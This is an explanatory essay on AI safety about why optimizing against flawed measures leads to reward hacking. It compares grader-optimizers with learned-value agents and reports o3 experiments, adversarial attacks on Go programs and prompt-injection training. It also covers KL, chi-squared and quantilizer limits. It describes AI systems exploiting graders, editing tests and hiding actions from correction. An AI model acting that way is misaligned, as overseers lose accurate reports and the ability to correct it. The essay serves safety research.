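Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, objects that Turner compares the two designs from different points of view. The designer wants diamonds as the designer understands them, but a grader-optimizer pursues what its grader counts as diamonds, and an agent with learned values pursues what the agent itself counts as diamonds. Either may find an option that meets its own standard but not the designer's. The agent with learned values would consider such an option a clever way to make diamonds, even though the designer would consider it an exploit. That agent seems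 free of internal conflict only because the description leaves out the designer.

Byrnes is right that learned values don't remove the conflict, but they may change how hard the agent looks for flaws in its objective. A grader-optimizer gains from every error that raises its score, so it always has a reason to study the grader. An agent with mistaken values gains only if its mistake makes it rate something undesirable above what the designers intended.

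A reflective agent might notice and correct such a mistake if it regards its concept as uncertain. Foster suggests that an agent with an unclear idea of diamonds could investigate what the word refers to and settle on the right concept. But an agent that definitely counts liemonds as diamonds will judge the correction by its present values. A comment on *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* compares this to someone who protects a paper cutout in the belief that it is the moon. If they accepted the correction, they would have to protect a huge rock far beyond their reach. By their current standard the cutout already counts as the moon, so the correction only lowers their chance of success.

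### Ideas that mislead without an attacker

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI safety, pointed to people as a warning. They resemble the agents Turner describes because they have learned values and can reflect on their own thinking, yet they often join cults or adopt disastrous ideologies. Turner replied that in most such cases other people had designed the ideas to win followers. Dai answered that many harmful religions and philosophies came from people who were sincerely trying to answer hard questions for themselves and were misled by the ideas they came up with.

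An agent is more likely to find a flaw in its objective if it considers more plans. Turner says that he usually considers at most three plans when he makes a decision. Suppose that one plan in 100,000 exploits a flaw, and that the agent would choose such a plan if it thought of it. Considering three plans then carries a 0.003% risk of finding one. But an agent that made 1,000 such decisions a day would consider 3,000 plans, with about a 3% chance of finding one each day. In a year it would consider about 1.1 million plans and should expect to find 11 that exploit a flaw. These figures treat plans as independent, and a careful agent might avoid a whole family of bad plans after recognizing one. Dai worries that an AI as capable as a human society might have to search as much as the whole society does, and might come across more dangerous ideas in unfamiliar territory.

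Turner conceded that people sometimes fall for misleading ideas, and said Dai's examples made him think this was more common than he had assumed. He also described how the adversary could arise inside an agent with several values. Someone who wants a golden laptop because they like luxury might stress that buying it would stimulate the economy, so that the plan also appeals to their concern for other people. This is ordinary motivated reasoning. Turner expects a sufficiently intelligent agent to settle such conflicts among its values, but people are intelligent and often fail to do so.

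He maintains that making a mistake differs from looking for one. This is a fair description of motives, and it should affect how often mistakes occur, but it doesn't limit how serious they can be. Someone who sincerely adopts a terrible ideology can do as much harm as someone who only pretends to believe it.

### Which agents the argument covers

The argument for worst-case failure applies directly to an agent that searches widely for the plan with the highest evaluation, whether that evaluation comes from a separate grader or from the agent's own value network.

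For an agent with learned values, two more conditions must hold. The agent must think of the bad plan, and it must prefer that plan to the good alternatives when it understands what the plan involves. A fake diamond that the agent would reject on closer inspection doesn't meet the second condition. A fake that is easy to make and fully satisfies the agent's concept of a diamond does, and the agent may then pursue it as hard as any grader-optimizer would. We can learn little about either condition from the average error of the agent's values. We would have to know which plans the agent tends to generate and how it handles unfamiliar cases.

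*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) similarly distinguishes what an agent could exploit from what it has reason to exploit. Turner's argument concerns only the latter. The paper considers approaches in which a helper model assists with aligning the main AI system, and it subjectively rates the main system's ability and incentive to exploit the helper. For imitation learning, in which a system copies examples of behaviour, it rates the incentive as low. For an approach that repeatedly amplifies and imitates an existing system, it rates the ability as high but the incentive still as low.

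### Where reinforcement learning against a grader falls

Most of today's training methods use some form of grader, but this doesn't automatically produce a grader-optimizer. Reward changes the network that chooses actions, and the changed network may or may not represent reward as something to pursue. A participant in the 2023 discussion gave the example of GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. Training greatly reduced its prediction errors, yet the model showed no sign of seeking out text that was easy to predict.

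Several aims can earn the same reward. Foster's example is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent has to reach a coin. If the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level during training, the agent might learn to go to the coin or to go right, and we can tell which it learned only by moving the coin. A language model trained on a reward model could likewise learn to do good work, to produce some feature that usually goes with good work, or to get high scores.

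When the grader makes errors that the model can find during training, aiming for a high score earns more reward than aiming for good work. Flawed graders may therefore help create agents that will exploit them. Turner, however, expects that a model will usually settle on a goal that correlated with reward early in training, before it understands the reward process well enough to aim for reward itself.

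Experiments on OpenAI's o3 give reason not to rely on that expectation. Højmark and colleagues found that a late checkpoint's behaviour depended much more on what it believed its grader rewarded than an early checkpoint's did. But a model that cares about its grade in tasks that look like tests may have other aims elsewhere, so it may not meet Turner's definition, which requires the evaluation to be the agent's main or only goal. Current models trained this way seem to fall between his two types, and the experiments suggest that more training can move them towards the grader-optimizer.

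The distinction also gives no protection during training, because reinforcement learning can teach a model the habit of exploiting its grader even if the model doesn't value high scores.

If a model does come to want high scores, developers might be able to give it some. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues for meeting an AI's wants when they are easy to satisfy, so that it doesn't have to do anything immoral or subversive to satisfy them. But if the AI also wants to disempower its developers, satisfying its desire for high scores would leave it free to concentrate on disempowering them. The approach would also do little for an agent that always prefers a higher score to the one it has, as a pure grader-optimizer would.

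## Do limits on capability keep the pressure bounded?

An agent with a reason to exploit its measure may still be unable to. A flaw matters only if the optimizer can find it, can reach it, and can profit from it before anyone corrects it. The chance that a particular flaw does harm is then a product:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{find}) \times P(\text{reach} \mid \text{found}) \times P(\text{profit in time} \mid \text{found and reached})$$

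If each factor is 10%, the flaw does harm once in a thousand cases. On this view, measures have flaws that optimization favours, but present systems are too limited to turn those flaws into serious harm. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how long those limits last.

### What would remove each limit

Finding a flaw takes computing power and information about the measure. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* distinguishes three levels of access. An optimizer may have only a general idea of how evaluators work, be able to query the evaluator, or have the evaluator's weights and code. A system that gets one attempt at an unfamiliar test can't learn by trial and error unless it can query the evaluator or run a copy of it. Keeping the evaluator secret doesn't reliably protect it, because human researchers have often fooled systems they had no access to.

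An agent can exploit a flaw in its measure only if it can take the actions required. A model that can only write text can't edit the tests that score its code, but developers remove this limit when they give the model tools. Greater skill also lets an agent exploit more flaws, as the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face showed.

Correction depends on people noticing the problem and responding in time. The theorems of Marklund and colleagues concern objectives fixed in advance, and they expect continual correction to work better. Designers can react to what they see the agent do, and the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of. But an agent may exploit a flaw many times before people fix it, up to 1,440 times if it can do so once a minute and the repair takes a day. Correction also fails if the agent hides what it is doing or if the harm is irreversible.

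Greater capability can weaken all three limits at once. If each factor in the product rises from 10% to 50%, the chance of harm rises from 0.1% to 12.5%.

### A helpful level of pressure

Marklund and colleagues also prove a theorem in favour of limiting capability, which they call Goldilocks' Law. The agent starts from a distribution P₀, which picks at random among the best policies available to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the goal. It then chooses the distribution P that maximizes

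$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim P}[U(\pi)] - \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, P_0)$$

Here U(π) is the expected score of policy π, and λ sets the optimization pressure. At λ = 0 the agent stays at P₀, and a larger λ gives the score more weight. The solution multiplies each policy's starting probability by e^{λU(π)} and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

According to the theorem, however little information about the goal a measure is allowed to contain, some measure within that limit and some positive λ give a higher expected true value than P₀. This requires only that the starting policies don't all have the same true value.

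The proof uses a measure equal to ηV plus random noise that is independent of V. A small η means that the measure contains little information about the goal. As the pressure rises from zero, the expected true value at first changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}[V]\,\Big|_{\lambda=0} = \eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{\pi \sim P_0}(V(\pi))\big]$$

This rate is positive, so a little pressure helps, but it may not help much. With η = 0.01, a variance of 0.25 and λ = 0.1, the gain is about 0.00025.

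Some poor measures aren't useful at any level of pressure, and the theorem doesn't rule them out. In general, the initial rate of change in V is the average covariance between U and V among the starting policies. If U were the exact opposite of V, this covariance would be negative and any pressure would do harm.

Designers also can't use the theorem to determine which level of pressure is safe. Suppose half of the starting policies are worth 0 and score 0, and almost all the others are worth 1 and score 1. One policy in a million is flawed, with a score of 3 and a true value of −100.

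| Pressure (λ) | Average score (U) | Average true value (V) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 2.5 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 1.08 | −3.2 |
| 10 | 3.00 | −99.9 |

A pressure of 2.5 works well here. But if the flaw scored 6 instead of 3, the same pressure would lower the average true value to −33. The measure's average error over the starting policies would barely change, from 0.000103 to 0.000106, so a designer who knew only the average error could not tell the two cases apart. Raising the pressure gradually would help only if the designer could see V fall. When the flaw scores 3, doubling the pressure from 2.5 to 5 lowers V from 0.90 to −3.2, while the score keeps rising.

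Developers limit pressure by keeping a model close to its base policy or by stopping training early. Marklund and colleagues point out that these constraints also limit how useful the system can be, which gives developers a reason to loosen them.

### How people keep one another in check

Rohin Shah has observed that people, who often work against each other, are fairly good at keeping one another in check without any deep understanding of how human minds work. He tentatively suggested that AI developers might preserve this situation step by step as their systems become more powerful, but he accepted the argument for worst-case failure for a superintelligence far smarter than people.

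One reply to Shah was that securing software against ordinary people already takes the same kind of approach as securing it against a superhuman attacker. The main difference, on this view, is that failures do much less harm when the attacker is human. Shah agreed, at least for a superintelligence that optimizes a utility function. He still doubted that the AI systems people deploy would resemble a single agent with fixed preferences, though he said he couldn't fully explain why.

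The difference in harm matters because checks between people fail all the time. Fraud and burglary continue, but societies cope because most losses are small enough to absorb and people can tighten the checks afterwards. Suppose a check has a 1% chance of failing each year. That may be acceptable to a bank that can refund its customers. But if a single failure would cause an irreversible disaster, the same check would carry about a 40% chance of disaster within 50 years.

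People are also roughly matched in ability. An auditor may be less clever than a fraudster, but rarely by much, and the fraudster can't make a thousand copies of himself to study the auditor. Shah's step-by-step approach therefore needs evaluators to improve about as fast as the systems they check.

### Attacks on Go programs

Programs that play the board game Go are a good test of whether a highly capable evaluator is hard to exploit. A modern Go program has a neural network that estimates who is winning, and it searches through possible moves to improve on that estimate. An opponent exploits flaws in this measure when it steers the game into positions the program misjudges. Because the opponent already aims to beat the program, these experiments test whether it can find and reach the flaws, not whether an AI system would want to exploit an evaluator.

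Similar attacks had already worked on weaker systems. On Daniel Filan's podcast about AI safety research, Adam Gleave described experiments on simulated robots, which he and his co-authors had presented in 2020. In a penalty shootout, an adversarial goalkeeper learned to fall over and wriggle on the ground, which made the kicker malfunction. A goalkeeper that moved at random didn't, and the kicker did well again when the researchers hid the adversarial goalkeeper from it. The adversaries trained for at most 20 million steps, compared with at least 500 million for their victims. The robots weren't expert players, though, and Gleave expected a program that searches ahead to be much harder to fool.

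In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo and let it run KataGo's network on any position. The adversary is an anticipating optimizer because it used the network to predict KataGo's replies when planning its moves.

Their first adversary tricked KataGo into ending the game too early. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and training it took 0.13% of the computing power (compute) used to train KataGo. The researchers blocked this trick by restricting when KataGo could end a game, then trained a new adversary. It found the "cyclic attack", in which KataGo forms a large ring of stones and fails to detect that the opponent is about to capture it.

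The cyclic adversary was trained with less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won over 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, far more than it needs to beat the best human players, the adversary still won 72% of games. The adversary loses to amateurs, so it didn't beat KataGo by playing Go well. The attack also worked on other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it.

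One of these experiments almost directly tests whether anticipation makes an optimizer more dangerous. The first adversary played a version of KataGo with a very shallow search. It won 15% of games when it predicted KataGo's replies from the network alone, and 88% when it also simulated KataGo's search. The adversary had the same training and the same opponent in both cases, so the gain came from a more accurate model of the victim. Simulating the search made planning take about eight times as much computation. Both versions had some model of KataGo, so the experiment doesn't compare anticipation with search that lacks any model of the victim.

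### Attempts to defend them

A frozen victim can't learn from its losses. Gleave said he would probably make reliable blunders at chess too if an opponent could keep playing him and erase his memory after every game. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) studied defenders that do learn.

KataGo's developer had already started some of its training games from positions based on the cyclic attack. The improved program never lost to the original adversary. But when Tseng and colleagues trained that adversary further, using 8% of the compute spent on the defence, its win rate went back up to 92%. Another adversary found a new attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions.

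In another experiment, an adversary looked for a new attack in each of nine rounds, and the program then learned to resist it. The program learned to beat every earlier adversary, but it still lost many games to the last one and to an adversary trained separately.

| Program | Adversary | Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's compute relative to the program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
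| KataGo, December 2023 | Two-stone trick | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Program after nine rounds | Last of the nine adversaries | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Program after nine rounds | Newly trained adversary | 512 | 81% | Under 5% |

Finally, the researchers tested whether the weakness came from KataGo's type of network, which processes the board through local patterns. They trained a program that used a vision transformer instead, and it reached the level of top human players. An adapted cyclic adversary beat it in 78% of games. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from self-play, the standard training method in which a program plays against itself and so meets only opponents that play as it does.

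The defences gave some protection. The newly trained adversary in the table won only 4% of games when the program searched 4,096 positions per move. KataGo's developer added more attack positions in February 2024, and the next adversary won 56% of games against the May 2024 version when it searched 65,536 positions per move. The original attack had won 72% against the undefended KataGo, even when KataGo searched over a hundred times as many positions.

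The defender even had an advantage in each round, because finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them. But the defender has to repair every serious flaw, because the adversary needs only one. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about this research, KataGo's developer wrote that there are combinatorially many possible kinds of cyclic position. If a position varied in just ten ways with three options each, there would be 59,049 kinds. A person who understands the trick can handle all of them, but the networks did not generalize reliably from the variants they had seen.

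Much larger networks might generalize better. KataGo's biggest networks take up less than a gigabyte, which is tiny compared with today's language models, and Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper network would solve the problem. But their results show that superhuman average play doesn't guarantee robustness.

### Evidence from outside Go

*Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found the same pattern in a neural network that identifies errors in quantum computers. Training the network on attacks cut the main exploit's successes by 96%, from 36,610 to 1,339. A new attacker trained from scratch against the improved network then found a different weakness, which accounted for most of its successes. The defence also lowered the network's accuracy on ordinary data from about 96% to 94.5%.

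Results for language models are more encouraging. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes training in which one model attacks others with prompt injections (malicious instructions placed in the material a model reads). The defenders learned to resist each strategy before the attacker moved on to another. Their robustness to attacks held out of training rose almost continuously, and defenders that faced trained attackers ended up the most robust.

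This is evidence that developers can strengthen an evaluator along with the optimizer. But the Go programs also did well against the attacks they had trained on, and they failed when researchers trained a new adversary against the finished system. Resisting a fixed set of unseen attacks is an easier test than resisting an adversary trained in that way.

### How long a limit lasts

To keep a growing blind search from becoming more likely to find a flaw in the evaluator, developers would have to halve the rate of flaws each time the search doubles in size. Suppose the search considers 1,000 candidates and one in a million exploits a flaw, so the chance of finding one is 0.1%. If the search doubles ten times and the evaluator stays the same, the chance rises to 64%. If developers halve the rate of flaws once every two doublings, it rises to about 3%. An optimizer that anticipates the evaluator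 could find a flaw without a larger search.

Anticipation can develop quickly. Over one training run, the difference that o3's beliefs about its grader made to how often it broke a promise grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Systems can also now work long enough to study an evaluator in detail, since even METR's strictest time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol is 11.3 hours. Expectations about what is possible can become outdated quickly too. In the interview with Filan, Gleave called it an open question whether anyone could beat a state-of-the-art Go system this way, and he and his colleagues had done so by 2022.

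Evaluators may improve quickly as well. In 2023, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* gave a 20% chance that researchers would solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that they would solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never would. "Solved" meant only that nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, so smaller losses would still be possible. The estimates are subjective, and the later work on language models in *GPT-Red* is a reason to raise the first one somewhat. But developers who rely on a capability limit still need to retest it for each new model, with an attacker at least as capable as that model.

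## Does regularization keep the pressure bounded?

Limits on capability weaken as AI systems improve, but developers can also restrain optimization through regularization, a penalty or rule that keeps the optimized policy close to the base policy. Its value against an anticipating optimizer depends on what it limits. One option is to cap every output's density ratio, which is its probability under the optimized policy divided by its probability under the base policy. This bounds the harm from rare flaws, even if the optimizer knows exactly where they are. The usual KL penalty limits only the average log of this ratio, so a policy can stay within a modest limit and still often show flaws that are very rare under the base policy.

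### The KL penalty

Training with a KL penalty looks for the policy π that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[U(y)] - b\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where b is the penalty weight. The objective in Goldilocks' Law has the same form, with λ = 1/b, and so does its solution. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one output to another can't improve the objective. The quantity U(y) − b log(π(y)/π₀(y)) must therefore be the same for every output, which gives

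$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{U(y)/b}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\big[e^{U(y)/b}\big]$$

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets KL-penalized RL as an update of beliefs, in which the base policy is the prior and a high score counts as evidence that an output is good.

If U lies between 0 and R, then Z is at least 1 and the exponential is at most e^{R/b}, so no output can become more than e^{R/b} times as likely as before. With R = 1 and b = 0.1, this cap is about 22,000. If U has no upper limit, there is no such cap.

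A small change in the regularization weight can turn a rare failure into the normal outcome, as in the example for Goldilocks' Law. In the toy system, ordinary outputs score 0.9 and a one-in-a-million flaw scores 1. With a weight of 0.01, the flaw appears 2% of the time, and halving the weight raises this to 99.8%.

The form of the penalty also matters. The post *when to use quantilization* warns about agents that maximize a mixture of an action's score and its log-probability under the base policy. Such an agent tends to settle on a single action, and if that action is flawed, the agent will take it every time. The KL penalty avoids this by also penalizing a policy for concentrating on one output.

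### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a design that caps the density ratio directly. A quantilizer ranks the base policy's outputs by score and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their base probabilities. Ignoring ties, its policy is

$$\pi_q(y) = \begin{cases} \pi_0(y)/q & \text{if } y \text{ is in the top fraction } q \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

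One can approximate a 1% quantilizer by drawing 1,000 outputs and picking one at random from the ten that score highest.

Let c(y) be any cost that is never negative, such as damage that U doesn't count. No output's density ratio exceeds 1/q, so the earlier density-ratio bound, with cost in place of error, gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_q}[c(y)] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}[c(y)]$$

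If human operators cause an average of $1 of unmeasured damage per action, a 1% quantilizer based on their behaviour causes an average of at most $100 per action. The proof makes no assumption about the cost c, so the bound holds even if an adversary chooses c after studying the policy. It also holds however well the agent understands its measure.

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports that Taylor also showed no other strategy with this guarantee achieves a higher average score. Any such strategy must obey the same cap, since an adversary could otherwise put the whole cost on an output that exceeds it. Giving the top-scoring outputs as much probability as the cap allows produces the highest average score. Best-of-100 sampling also raises no output's probability by more than a factor of 100, but if scores follow a standard normal distribution, it averages 2.51, while a 1% quantilizer averages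 2.67.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. You don't need to know that any particular apple is sound. A search for the apple with the most extreme properties might find the rotten one.

The cap also reduces a risk in satisficing, an older approach that accepts any action whose score is good enough. A satisficing agent might build a second agent that maximizes the score without restraint, since this would be an effective way to reach the threshold. If the base policy almost never builds such an agent, a quantilizer will rarely do so either.

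### Comparing the limits on a rare flaw

Suppose a flaw has a base probability of one in a million. A 1% quantilizer makes it at most 100 times as likely, so it produces the flaw at most 0.01% of the time. Every output it can choose has a density ratio of 100, so the quantilizer's KL divergence from the base distribution is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats.

Now suppose that developers impose only the KL limit of 4.6 nats. A policy can use the whole allowance to make the flaw likelier and otherwise behave like the base policy. If p is the flaw's base probability and a is its new probability, the KL divergence is

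$$a\log\frac{a}{p} + (1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-p}$$

With p = 0.000001 and a = 0.38, the first term is about 4.88 and the second about −0.30, for a total of roughly 4.6. The KL limit alone therefore allows the flaw about 38% of the time, 3,800 times as often as the quantilizer does.

An optimizer won't necessarily use its whole allowance to produce flaws. In the earlier example of a measure with one flaw per million candidates, each flaw scores 10 and is worth −100. The policy with the highest average score within 4.6 nats produces a flaw about 33% of the time, and its average true value is about −32, compared with about 2.65 for the 1% quantilizer.

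### A million decisions

Over a million decisions, the base policy would produce about one flaw, the 1% quantilizer up to 100, and the KL-limited policy up to 380,000. If a single flaw would do irreversible harm, the quantilizer provides little protection, because it could have a 63% chance of producing one within 10,000 decisions. The KL-limited policy could have a 99% chance of producing one within ten decisions.

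Sequences of decisions can also do harm that no single decision does. Suppose an agent makes 20 choices between two options that the base policy picks equally often. If the agent is a 50% quantilizer, it can pick its preferred option every time, which only doubles that option's probability at each choice. But the base policy has about a one in a million chance of producing any particular sequence of 20 choices, and the agent can produce its preferred sequence every time. If that sequence spells out harmful computer code, limiting each choice separately does not prevent the harm.

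Developers could instead quantilize the whole sequence. This restores the cap of 1/q but gives up most of the benefit. With a million independent decisions and normally distributed scores, a 1% quantilizer raises the average score per decision by 2.67 when applied to each decision, but by only 0.0027 when applied once to the whole sequence. The post *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* presents an efficient algorithm for repeated decisions, but the algorithm assumes a form of independence between the costs of different decisions, and the code example violates that assumption.

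KL limits have a similar problem in long tasks. If a policy diverges from the base policy by only 0.01 nats per token (a word or part of a word), the total over 10,000 tokens is 100 nats. Only 13.8 nats are needed for a policy to always produce a flaw that the base policy produces one time in a million.

### Errors with heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average score with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero if the scores have a heavy tail. A heavy tail means that the probability of an extreme score falls more slowly than any exponential.

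Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³, so a score above 1,000 has a base probability of one in a billion. A policy that raises this to 1% gains about 15 points on average, with a KL divergence of 0.15. It could get the same gain with a KL divergence of 0.0003 by producing scores above a million once in 100,000 outputs. The policy can use a more extreme flaw less often for the same gain, which here reduces the KL divergence. With an exponential tail, extreme scores are so rare that the KL divergence would be about 10 in both cases.

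If the goal V has a light tail, a policy this close to the base policy has almost the same true value as the base policy, however high its score. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. The name is a little misleading, because the true value only falls back to its starting level.

These policies exist, but training might not find them. With a fixed penalty weight, Kwa and colleagues think the score and the KL divergence are more likely to both grow, and V may grow with them. They are more pessimistic about training that holds KL divergence near a target, as Ziegler and colleagues did by adjusting b. In their informal model, an agent can change the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits a flaw and how extreme those exploits are. More extreme exploits add to the KL divergence, so the agent must reduce it elsewhere to stay near the target. Once exploits supply most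 of the score, the agent loses less score by lowering the quality of its ordinary answers than by exploiting less often.

The same paper has a positive result for light-tailed errors that are independent of V. If V and the error are both normally distributed and V has variance 1, the KL-penalized solution raises the average V by 1/b, so weakening the penalty keeps helping. The theorem is stated too broadly, for all light tails. If the error is instead exponential with a mean of 1, the average V rises by less than 1 while b is above 1, and no optimal policy exists once b falls to 1.

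Independence is also a demanding assumption. Suppose V is normal with variance 1, and the measure makes errors only where V lies between −1 and 1, with the errors averaging zero at every value of V. If these errors are large enough, they will account for nearly all of the highest scores. Strong selection then leaves V at no more than 1, although V has no upper limit.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and used the larger one to score 16,000 sequences written by a language model. The scores looked approximately normally distributed, except that the larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They then searched for sequences that the larger model overrated. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and its probability under the base model was about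 e^−1340. Producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

The KL penalty works well for that flaw. But the search covered very few of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences, and an anticipating optimizer might find one that scores far higher or is far more likely under the base policy. Light tails also don't explain why Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall under optimization. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and quality are not independent, and conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain the success of training on human feedback.

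Capping the reward would rule out catastrophic Goodhart, but it can introduce other errors. For example, a stock-trading agent whose reward for profit is capped in both directions has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### Penalties that grow with the density ratio

The chi-squared divergence replaces the average logarithm of the density ratio with the average ratio itself:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right] - 1$$

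This average is the coverage term in the earlier bound on a policy's error, so a chi-squared penalty limits the term that makes the bound grow. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) uses this property to cancel the error from moving away from the base policy, and notes that KL divergence is never larger than chi-squared divergence. The penalty's weight must still be chosen carefully, because a strong penalty prevents useful changes and a weak one permits overoptimization.

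A 1% quantilizer has a chi-squared divergence of 99 and a KL divergence of 4.6. If developers set each limit at the level this quantilizer reaches, the highest probability a policy could give a flaw is:

| Limit | Flaw with base probability of one in a million | Flaw with base probability of one in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Density ratio of at most 100 | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| Chi-squared divergence of at most 99 | 1% | 0.1% |
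| KL divergence of at most 4.6 | 38% | 28% |

Making the flaw 100 times rarer reduces the risk 100-fold under the density-ratio cap and tenfold under the chi-squared limit, but it hardly helps under the KL limit. A low average error therefore protects developers who cap density ratios much more than those who cap KL divergence.

Chi-squared penalties also work for many heavy tails. In the example where the chance of a score above t is 1/t³, switching to the more extreme scores kept the gain in the average at 15 points but lowered the KL divergence. The same switch would raise the chi-squared divergence from about 100,000 to 100 million. This protection disappears if the tail is so heavy that the scores have infinite variance.

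In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) apply the chi-squared penalty to agents that act over many steps. They require the measure to correlate with the goal under the base policy, and define reward hacking as a fall in true reward below the base policy's level. For example, average vehicle speed is a reasonable measure of traffic flow while people drive normally, but an agent that controls some of the cars may raise it without shortening journeys.

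Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty compares how often the two policies visit each combination of state and action, while the standard penalty compares only the actions chosen in each state. A single unusual steering command barely changes a policy's actions, but it may leave the car off the road for the rest of the journey. They tested both penalties on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and language model training. Penalizing differences in visits gave higher true reward in every environment. In some environments, they struggled to find a strength for the action penalty that prevented hacking and still allowed a real improvement.

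### Training against the worst goal that fits the evidence

Developers can also prepare for every goal consistent with what they know. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) assumes that the measure has correlation r with the goal under the base policy, and trains the agent to do as well as possible under the worst goal with that correlation.

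Suppose we measure scores and true values in standard deviations from their base averages. One part of the true value follows the score, and the rest is unrelated to it under the base policy. In the worst case, everything the new policy does differently makes the unrelated part worse. If u is the new policy's average score, its gain in true value is at least

$$r\,u - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - u^2}$$

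For a 1% quantilizer with normally distributed scores, u is 2.67 and χ² is 99. A correlation of 0.99 guarantees a gain of about 1.3. With a correlation of 0.9, the bound is −1.8, so the quantilizer could do worse than the base policy. The bound guarantees an improvement only if the correlation exceeds about 0.96.

Liu and colleagues compared their method with the one from *Correlated Proxies* in five simulated environments. Theirs did better under the worst-case goal and remained competitive under the actual goal. They also found that the older method performed better when they more thoroughly trained the neural network that estimates its density ratio. That network can be wrong about rare behaviour. In the pandemic and glucose tasks it flagged no behaviour outside the base policy's range, which Liu and colleagues say may mean that it couldn't detect rare events.

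Behaviour that the base policy never shows is the hardest case, because no correlation measured under that policy constrains its value. It can therefore be arbitrarily bad under the worst-case goal. Liu and colleagues left episodes with such behaviour out of their worst-case averages and reported the frequency of those episodes separately. The averages cover uncommon behaviour but not entirely new behaviour, where an anticipating optimizer might do the most damage.

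Developers must also choose r. Liu and colleagues selected values from 0.3 to 0.9 by searching for the best worst-case result. Assuming too low a correlation makes the agent overcautious. A variant of the method avoids some of this caution by assuming that the goal is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration. Its advantage shrank when the goal included features missing from training.

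### Stopping early

The simplest way to limit the pressure is to stop training before the true reward falls. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) optimized flawed measures in thousands of small simulated environments, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments.

Their stopping rule represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state. A reward function is a direction in this space, and a policy's reward is how far it lies in that direction. Training moves the policy towards higher U until it meets a boundary, then along the boundary at a growing angle to the direction of U. If the directions of U and V differ by at most 40 degrees, any step less than 50 degrees from U is less than 90 degrees from V, so it also raises V. Training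 should stop when no such step remains.

This rule prevented the fall in every case that Karwowski and colleagues tested, although average reward losses ranged from 10% to 44%. The rule requires knowing only the maximum angle for V, but this is a demanding requirement because the angle depends on states that the base policy hardly ever visits. A low average error under the base policy therefore doesn't establish the maximum angle. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that developers of general-purpose AI can't locate the breaking point in advance and therefore need a principled limit on optimization.

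### What a limit costs

A cap on density ratios applies to good outputs as well as flawed ones. If the base policy would find a new mathematical proof once in a billion attempts, a 1% quantilizer would find it at most once in ten million. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects quantilizers to reduce performance significantly, because they restrict an agent's planning everywhere, and doubts that their benefits will justify the loss. It also discusses limiting how far ahead training rewards an agent for planning, which can prevent multi-step exploits without weakening the agent on short tasks.

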